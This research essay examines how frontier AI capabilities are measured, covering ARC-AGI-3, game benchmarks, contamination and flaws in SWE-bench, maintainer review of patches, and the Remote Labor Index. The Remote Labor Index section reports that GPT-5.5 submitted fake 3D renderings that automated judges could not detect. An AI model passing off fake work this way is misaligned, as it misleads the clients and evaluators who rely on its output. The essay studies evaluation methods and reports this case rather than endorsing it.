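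Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their evidence comes from the CRUX project, in which frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This shows a gap, but one round of reviews can't show that the gap is growing. Accept-or-reject decisions can also hide progress. If one year's papers were hopeless and the next year's were nearly good enough, reviewers would reject both, and open-ended ability would seem unchanged while verifiable scores kept climbing.

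Both sides could be right about the work they looked at, since models can improve quickly at vague coding problems while still failing to write a publishable paper. They disagree about how far the improvement extends beyond tasks that a program can check, and a trend in one kind of work plus a single judgment about another isn't enough evidence to settle that.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models. It would help to measure the gap between checkable and open-ended work in months, because dates don't depend on anyone's choice of scale. Reviewers could set fixed, rising standards for each kind of work, such as what they would expect from a student, a new hire and a senior researcher, and record when a model first meets each one. If models meet the student standard 12 months later in open-ended work than in checkable work, and the new-hire standard 20 months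 later, the gap is growing. The result would still depend on how well the reviewers matched the standards across the two kinds of work, and it wouldn't reveal the cause. Open-ended work is hard to grade and has few good environments, so a delay would be consistent with both explanations.

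## Unfamiliar games as tests of general competence

A program can check whether a player has won a game, so games are easy to grade even if no laboratory has trained a model on them. An unfamiliar game can therefore test whether training in mathematics, code and office work also taught agents more general skills. If it did, they should work out the rules about as quickly as people do, but if they are good only at what developers trained them for, they should play badly.

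A fair test needs a game that is new to the model, which rules out most commercial games because fans have published walkthroughs of them. Ordinary people must also have played it, or a low score may only mean that the game is hard. People and models need the same information, since a model that reads the game's internal memory is taking a different test from a person who looks at the screen. The testers have to describe the scaffold, which may handle some of the memory or planning. They also have to limit moves, time or money, or a model could win by trying everything.

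### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is the test that comes closest to meeting these conditions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols.

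*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the designers checked the games for novelty by writing programs to solve them. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. The designers also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's score on that level is

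(baseline actions / model's actions)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore gets 1%. In a five-level game, the levels have weights from 1 to 5. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a model takes 10, 20 and 40 actions on the first three levels, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

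(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 11%

Someone who matched the baseline on those three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. The testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level.

A score of 100% is much better than an average person's, because the baseline ignores everyone who failed to complete the level and squaring the ratio heavily penalizes slow players. The average human tester scored about 48%, according to an estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

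Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time before each move. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needs, but not how much computation it uses.

### Launch scores and current scores

The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 private ones to test companies' models and another 55 for a competition. At launch, the best model on the private games was Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.5%. The record was still only 7.8% in July, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2%, as The Decoder reported. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for December, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

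| Model | Standard scaffold | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

In the standard scaffold, the model has to rely on notes it selects to carry forward. The scaffold in the last column also retains the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the conversation when it gets long.

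ARC Prize's scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI found in July that turning on the memory features it uses in its own products raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. François Chollet, who designed the test, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all customers and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3.

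With these features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. The comparison also slightly favors the model, which can keep exact coordinates in its working memory while a person has to remember them.

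Even so, models that could barely get past a tutorial in March were learning whole games by September, with less experience than a typical successful human player needed. ARC Prize doesn't regard this progress as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

### Turning a game into a programming task

Some researchers built scaffolds specifically for these games. A team at Duke University let Opus 4.6 use Python to search the record of its earlier moves. The score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The team had developed the scaffold using three other public games, and the foundation concluded that such tools don't carry over reliably to unseen games.

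In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a later scaffold that has models write each game's rules as a program. The model compares the program's predictions with what happens in the game, corrects the program, and uses it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the scaffold scored 99% on the public games. That score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with another scaffold.

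Both teams could study the public games in advance, and those games are easier than the private ones. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. But the models' weights didn't change in these experiments, so the models must already have had much of the ability they needed.

That ability may have come from training on code. A model can write a game with fixed rules as a short program, and playing well then becomes a search problem like those programmers routinely solve. Astra works in a similar way. In its notes, it recorded the positions and mechanisms of one game in a compact algebraic shorthand. When ARC Prize let it run code in a game with guards and patrols, it built a maze solver, added combat rules, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

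If this is right, training in coding environments can improve performance in domains that look nothing like coding, provided that the model can turn the task into code and check that code quickly. A contract negotiation doesn't meet this condition, because nobody can write a short program that predicts what the other side's lawyer will do and correct it after every move.

### Pokémon with less and less help

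Pokémon games take much longer than ARC's puzzles. The player explores a large world, trains a team of creatures and defeats eight gym leaders before the final battles. Early in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 actions to reach the area of the third gym. Its scaffold gave it a navigation tool and a text description of the game's state, read from the game's memory.

Google's Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, then a hard fan-made version of *Yellow* in August and *Crystal* in November. Its operators kept improving the scaffold as they watched it play. In later runs, they removed their hand-written helper agents and gave Gemini tools to make its own. That year, GPT-5 also finished *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. By the summer of 2026, both Claude Fable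 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, using only images of the screen.

The trend is clear, but the numbers from different projects are not comparable. A step may be a single button press in one project and a command that walks the character across a town in another. Anthropic announced the Fable 5 run without disclosing the number of steps or attempts, the cost, or the scaffold's code.

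These runs also don't show what a model does in an unfamiliar game, because models know Pokémon very well. Qingze Hu, a fan who built a minimal scaffold to repeat Anthropic's run, noticed that Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game first showed it. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu attributes half of the model's fluency to memorized walkthroughs. Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* describes a seven-hour, $94 run of 2,000 decisions in which the model remembered that game's region just as completely.

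Hu next chose a better test, a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026, with the same model and scaffold. The model has no memorized route for this game, though it still knows how Pokémon battles work. A difference in speed between this game and *FireRed* would therefore roughly measure how much the walkthroughs help. It would be a weaker measure of how the model copes with rules it has never seen.

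### Board games, card games and text adventures

Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card game about exploring a wilderness, because models were unlikely to know it. The game is almost entirely text, so poor vision can't be the main reason for a low score. People take two to four hours to play the part used in the test. Epoch scores players by the share of 21 objectives they complete, and compares models' scores with those of average and top human players.

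In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that frontier models scored far below expert humans and didn't improve over 30 playthroughs. By October, GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Finding such a card is part of playing well, and strong human players look for them too. But once a model relies on it, its score is weak evidence of how well it plays the rest of the game, and Epoch has now banned the card.

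Epoch also compares each score with the one its Capabilities Index predicts, which helps separate a specific weakness at Earthborne Rangers from general weakness. A model that scores far below the prediction may owe some of its index score to training that doesn't help in an obscure card game.

Models have also improved at Slay the Spire, a popular computer card game, and its sequel. Early in 2026 they could barely win, but now they win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in the sequel, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, though familiarity with the original probably helped.

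Some researchers test models on a collection of games to avoid depending on one. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* uses text adventures, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and progress depends on reaching checkpoints on the way to the end. Unlike the scaffold used with Sol, this one keeps the complete history of the game, so a deleted record can't explain why a model forgets where it has been.

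### Improvement during a run

Most game tests measure how well a model plays, but how quickly it improves matters more for unfamiliar work. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measured this on 134 tasks, including 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in professional work such as law and finance, and 8 in games. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can test its work locally, submit it to a hidden grader and use the feedback to revise it.

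The researchers ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on each task. Single runs were erratic, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. The average across tasks followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the best score so far after t hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time the agent takes to reach half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. If t_mid is 3 hours and β is 1, the agent reaches 25% of its ceiling after one hour, 50% after three and 80% after twelve.

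The same formula fitted games, software, mathematics and professional work, but each kind of work had its own ceiling, speed and steepness. The common formula is therefore compatible with very different amounts of learning, and does not establish that agents learn on the job in much the same way whether or not developers trained them for the domain. The formula is also flexible, and three other S-shaped curves fitted the overall data almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39. The average for games comes from only eight games.

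Agents improved during these runs, whereas the models Epoch tested did not improve over 30 playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers. Part of the difference comes from measuring each agent's best score so far. Scores of 10, 30, 20 and 15 on four attempts are recorded as 10, 30, 30 and 30, which looks like progress even if the 30 was luck. Luck can't fully explain the improvement, because agents did better in one continuous run than in a series of fresh starts. *EdgeBench* also gives agents more to learn from, including local tests and repeated feedback from the grader.

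### Why models fail

Failures in these games fall into four rough groups, and missing environments are a better explanation for some than for others.

Some models misread the screen. Hu notes that the best models completed only 0.48% of the games on VideoGameBench, where they play from raw screenshots in real time. A model that reasons well may still score low on such a test, so EdgeBench leaves out tasks where vision is the main difficulty. Perception was a smaller problem in ARC-AGI-3. The Duke scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% with the same input, so the model could evidently read the grid. Developers might improve weak vision with more screen-based environments or with better image data in pretraining.

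**Memory.** Sol gained 25 points on the public ARC games when OpenAI stopped the scaffold from discarding its reasoning. Its training hadn't changed, so a lack of training environments can't explain that gain. It may help explain the remaining 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores in the table. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and they may get little practice at playing from their own notes. Training environments that reward good notes might close the gap.

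**Exploration.** Before Astra, models often tested the wrong ideas. ARC Prize used coding agents to sort through 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5 mistook one new game for Breakout, and both models repeatedly identified games as Tetris, Frogger or other classics that they only resembled. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. It applied a version of this theory to the second level and never recovered.

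Missing training environments are a plausible cause here. A coding task states the goal, and its tests define success, so an agent rarely has to work out what it is supposed to do. But part of the problem came from what the models had already learned, because they knew too much about old games and applied that knowledge too readily.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did but not use that knowledge. In a painting game, Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that one key rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two actions to reproduce the target picture. A slightly later Claude model could plan well after writing the rules as a program, so Opus 4.7 may have lacked the habit of building such a model of the game, which training can reward.

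The two companies' models also failed differently. Opus 4.7 settled on a wrong theory and acted on it, while GPT-5.5 kept proposing theories, sometimes including the right one, without settling on any. If neither company had trained on such games, counting training environments by subject can't explain this difference. It could come from habits the models learned in other domains.

### When a test becomes a training target

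ARC-AGI-3 was new to everyone in March but didn't stay new, and its two predecessors show what can happen once a test is familiar. When OpenAI's o3 broke the record on the first ARC test in December 2024, Chollet said that OpenAI had trained it on that test's public training set (quoted in Willison, 2024). During a check on the second test, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although neither ARC nor the numbering was in the prompt, so the model had almost certainly seen a lot of ARC data.

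A developer who hasn't seen the secret questions can still have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two tests, intentionally or not. For the third, it deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

That makes memorization useless but doesn't prevent training on similar games. Such games are close to ideal training environments because they run at a thousand frames per second, they restart instantly, and a program can detect when the player has won. They cost almost nothing to use compared with a replica of Slack or a panel of lawyers. Outsiders can't tell whether any laboratory has trained on thousands of them.

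The foundation's own competition shows how well a system can score when it is prepared for the test. According to ARC Prize, a small open model from Tufa Labs that plays by writing and running Python was in the lead at midyear. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though on different private games. Nobody would expect the winning system to match Astra at mathematics or office work.

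Programs that generate new games offer some protection against developers training on the test games. Researchers have built one that produces two-player card games with hidden information, so testers can use a fresh set each time. A laboratory could still train on games from the same generator, but its agent would have to learn the whole family of games rather than a fixed list.

### What a fast rise can show

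The jump from 0.5% to near-perfect scores shows that the weakness seen in March was not a fundamental limit on language models' ability to learn unfamiliar rules. It came partly from the scaffold, and better models had removed most of the rest by September.

The reason the scores rose is less clear. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that language models remain tied to task-specific training and automate a domain only when they have enough knowledge of it and exact feedback. If so, the games should have stayed hard until someone trained models for them. Either someone did, or the paper underestimated how well skills transfer from other training.

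Either explanation could account for the speed of the rise. If environment selection is the cause, agents should start weak and improve quickly in a neglected domain that is easy to check. But a general improvement in memory, coding and planning would produce the same rise even without any games in training. Progress at Slay the Spire and Earthborne Rangers over the same months is slight evidence for general improvement, since those games have very different rules and interfaces. The evidence would be stronger if Astra hadn't relied on one card.

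A model's first score on a new test is more informative than its successor's score six months later, because the developer can't have trained the first model for a format it didn't know about. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but that test is meant to measure whether models can invent new ideas, so a low first score could reflect a harder task. A cleaner experiment would use games that are about as hard for people as those in ARC-AGI-3 but have a different interface and were kept secret by their designers. If Astra and Fable 5.2 beat the human baseline on those games on the first day, training on lookalike games could not easily explain the result.

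## Benchmark scores against performance in real work

Most of the tests in a launch announcement are older than the model, although ARC-AGI-3 was new to the first models that took it. A developer who knows what a test looks like can raise the model's score without making the model much more useful. A capability profile based on benchmarks may therefore reflect what developers aimed at more accurately than how useful the model is to customers.

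### How a test becomes a training target

Suppose a new benchmark contains 200 accounting tasks. A laboratory can try to get a good score without training on any of them. It can send a seller the published description and order 2,000 similar tasks with the same folder layout, accounting software and style of grader. It can then train several versions of its model on different mixtures of data, run each on the benchmark, and release the one that scores best.

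Picking the model version with the highest benchmark score raises the reported score even if the model is no better. If ten versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points above the true level on average. A team that makes many training data decisions this way will also drift toward whatever the benchmark rewards, even if no test questions enter the training data.

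The clearest public example of benchmark-targeted training is NVIDIA's finance environment, which uses the same search tools as the benchmark it prepares models for. Such environments are easy to buy because some companies that write tests also sell training material. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page describes a benchmark that tests whether agents follow long company policies, in which every task is an RL environment. Mercor runs a benchmark of tasks in banking, law and consulting. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe 206 tasks that they made with 14 specialist data partners. A laboratory can evidently buy practice material in the same format as a test from the company that wrote it, though none of this proves that anyone trained on lookalikes of these particular tests.

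### Telling memory, practice and skill apart

A model may score well because it saw the test's questions or answers during training, which researchers call contamination. It may have practised on similar tasks. Or it may have a real skill, which can be narrow or broad. These invented scores show how a tester could distinguish the causes if only one were at work:

| Cause of the high score | Published test | New tasks, same format | Same work, new format and reviewer | Different work |
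|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 80 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Benchmark-targeted training | 80 | 78 | 50 | 40 |
| Narrow skill | 80 | 78 | 75 | 40 |
| Broad skill | 80 | 78 | 75 | 70 |

A model that memorized a benchmark's answers does worse as soon as the questions are new. If it instead trained on similar questions, it can handle new ones but does worse when the instructions come in a client's rambling email and a person judges the result. Real models do worse for a mix of these reasons. The new tasks may also be harder, so the tester needs people, or a model with no special preparation, to take both the original and new tests for comparison.

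Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests models on ten tasks, such as correcting bills and migrating customers, in private code that the company licensed from businesses. No model could have found this code on the web. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, far below the scores of leading models on public coding tests. With only ten tasks and no matched public set, it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to harder tasks.

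### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the best-known test of coding agents for a year and a half. It contains 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, and automatic tests hidden from the model check its repairs. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

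In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

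Many of the tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One task was to add support for type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a new function by the name it had in the original fix, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Another report described one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked for two others.

If all 82 faulty tasks required information missing from their reports, a model without that information could score at most about 84%. The record was already 80.9%, so further gains would have had to come largely from information that the reports left out. Some models had such information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the report didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that the software had added this parameter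 around version 4.1.

To find out how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, while a judging model recorded how much new detail they produced. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or repairs. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one repair, including the line numbers, from a prompt that gave little more than the task's ID. The projects' code is public and many developers train on it, so the models may have memorized this material without anyone deliberately training on the benchmark.

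Fu and colleagues had to guard against a different kind of cheating, in which an agent looks up a repair in the project's later history. OpenAI's published reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified were faulty tests and contamination, not this loophole.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew that recommendation too. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged 34.1% to be broken. They thought the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was weak tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The other 24.7% had faults that would mostly make good solutions fail.

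A model that failed all of the tasks in that 24.7% could score at most about 75%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them. It may have guessed well, remembered the projects, or learned from thousands of similar tasks what such tests usually require. OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in the older test, and no model reproduced a complete repair. Practice on similar tasks is therefore a plausible cause, though nobody has shown it directly.

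### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Bad work can also pass tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests.

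The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores still averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

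Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug, or broke something else. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the tests don't measure. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models, although it passed the tests on almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (61 and 63). Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Developers can evidently improve something that the usual tests don't cover, and some companies have done it better than others. This supports Karpathy's guess that clumsy code comes from missing rewards and not from a fundamental obstacle.

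METR doesn't regard the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might have prevented many rejections. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and the newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The gap appeared to widen by about 10 points a year, but this trend became small and statistically insignificant when METR included only the models that led the field at release, and it reversed in one of the three projects.

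METR's earlier study of the same question used much larger tasks. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study. But the earlier study covered only one model and 18 tasks, and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

METR's and OpenAI's findings on how often the tests reject good work seem to conflict, but they are compatible because a model can write a bad patch for a task that also has unfair tests. OpenAI audited tasks that its model found hard, looking for tests that could reject a correct solution, and found faults in most of them. METR's maintainers checked whether failed patches for 27 bug reports were any good, and found only one report where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

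### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses human judgment instead of automatic tests to evaluate agents on paid work. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations, audio, data analysis and web apps. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

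| Reported | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic published the November figures when it launched Fable 5.2. Press reports give Fable 5 a slightly higher score, 16.1%, because US export controls had interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects. On the full set of 240 projects, 2.5% means 6 were acceptable and 41.3% means about 99 were.

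Some of the rise came from the scaffold around the models. By July, the Center was using one in which a second agent played a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, and $50 for the other models. All three models in the July round used this kind of scaffold, but Fable 5 still finished nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8.

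Training directly for this test would be harder than training for a coding benchmark. The AI judges that the Center tried overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate by a factor of almost 3 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings that a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. A laboratory that used such an AI judge in training would reward the fakes. Human judges would avoid that problem, but they would have to open and inspect the files from every attempt.

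Models do much better on professional benchmarks with more standardized tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists Opus 5.5 at 73.5% on tasks in banking, law and consulting, and OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Both models complete only about 21% of the freelance projects. Targeted training may contribute to these gaps of about 50 points, but so may the kind of work, since writing a consulting memo doesn't require building a 3D object.

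### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI also relies on human graders when it tests AI on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. One task included many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart, while Hong and colleagues show a simple one made by an Epoch designer.

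In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work.

An index calculated from benchmarks did not show a large difference that Epoch's staff could see. OpenAI may have done more benchmark-targeted training, or Anthropic may have trained on work more like Epoch's. Both explanations attribute the gap to developers' choices. However, Epoch uses so few tasks that much of the gap could come from two or three that happen to suit one model. The ranking also depends on the type of work. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, which covers fields such as chip design, finance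 and law, but Kan and colleagues found it weak at software engineering.

### More code, slightly more software

If agents are as good at coding as the benchmarks suggest, programmers who use them should finish more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. These are the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

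| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

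They explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines what arrives from the previous stage, A, with human effort, H. With equal weights, which are a simplification, the output is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily AI output (A) can replace human effort (H). It is estimated at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If A and H both start at 1, doubling A while H stays the same raises total output by 21%. Even an infinite A would raise it by only 26%, because someone still has to review the code and decide what to release.

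This study provides little evidence about how capable the agents are. Releases could lag behind code because the code is poor, reviewers are busy, or a company only wants to release four versions a year. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which may have benefited more.

### The gap between simulation and reality

*This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, attributes uneven AI capabilities across domains to how well developers can simulate the work. A robot can learn to walk in simulation because the floor stays where it is. The robotics company Figure collected years' worth of simulated practice in a few hours, and its real robot could then walk without further adjustment. Hammering a nail is harder because the result depends on friction and on many small forces between the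 hand and the hammer. If the simulation gets these slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that fails with a real hammer.

Lee compares programming and mathematics to walking because training conditions closely match real use. Python follows the same rules in training as in a customer's product, and a proof that Lean accepts will probably satisfy mathematicians. Most office jobs are more like hammering because they involve other people, whom nobody can simulate accurately. Lee therefore doesn't expect AI to massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

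This is close to the environment-selection claim but has a different implication. Developers can fix a weakness caused by neglect by building environments for that domain, but if they can't simulate the domain faithfully, agents will learn more bad habits from more environments of the same kind.

METR's results suggest that Lee puts the boundary in the wrong place. Coding environments reproduce the computer perfectly, yet maintainers would reject half of the patches that pass the tests. Coding therefore has its own gap between simulation and reality, mostly because the grader leaves out the maintainer's judgment. A laboratory could narrow this gap by paying maintainers to write rubrics, which is easier than simulating a whole office.

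Poor simulation doesn't always rule out training either. Lee's hammer example comes from a 2017 study in which combining trial and error with human demonstrations produced a much more natural grip. Developers can do the same for office work by recording experts, though Lee points out that collecting human data is slower and more expensive than simulation.

### Missing context, slow organizations and strict reviewers

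Even a capable agent may do badly in a job because nobody told it what long-serving employees know. METR once compared outside engineers with its own staff on problems from its own code, and the staff were 5 to 18 times faster. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses this result to argue that METR's human times are too long. The outsiders were skilled programmers too, so the result also shows how much context matters. An agent seeing a company's code for the first time is in the same position as the outsiders, and training on more coding tasks won't give it knowledge specific to that company, such as why the billing system has two tax tables.

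Demirer similarly told MIT Sloan that AI tools can clear bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. But missing context can't explain all of the failures, because the freelance projects come with a brief and the necessary files, and Epoch's designers supplied examples of their style.

Organizational slowness explains the weak growth in releases better than it explains why work is rejected. In August, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents write. Output still rose, including sales per representative and the number of contracts processed. These jobs involve other people, although employees presumably still dealt with the customers.

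Review delays are also partly due to lower code quality. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 companies, found that after companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of code changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. A queue alone would not explain why a larger share needed revision.

Strict reviewers account for part of METR's gap. The gap is 24 points after adjusting for the human patches that maintainers rejected, and would be 35 points without that adjustment. So just under a third of the raw gap comes from maintainers being inconsistent or stricter than the projects had originally been, and the rest is specific to the models' work.

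### What the rise on freelance projects means

By November 2026, the best agent did acceptable work on two in five projects in the Remote Labor Index. Thirteen months earlier, the index had looked like strong evidence that agents couldn't do professional work. Whatever held agents back in 2025 was therefore not a permanent limit of language models, and agents can improve at work that only a person can judge.

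The rise looks sudden, but a fairly steady improvement in reliability could have produced all of it. Suppose a client accepts a project only if it meets ten requirements, and the agent meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 69% to 91.5%, the share of projects the agent completes rises from 2.4% to 41%. The same arithmetic helps explain how a model can meet 65% of Epoch's criteria without producing any work that Epoch would accept.

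Environment selection could explain that improvement if laboratories bought environments for design, audio and 3D work, and Kourabi and Patel did report growing spending on photography, music and design. But the projects cover 23 fields, and all of them require some of the same habits, such as reading the brief carefully, opening the finished file and fixing what is wrong. Surge AI's office training taught a model to check its coding work, and the second agent in the Center's scaffold does some of the same checking without any training. Improvement in these shared habits seems a simpler explanation than good new environments in most of the 23 fields. Scores by field would be better evidence, because shared habits should raise nearly all of them, while selected environments should raise some much more than others.

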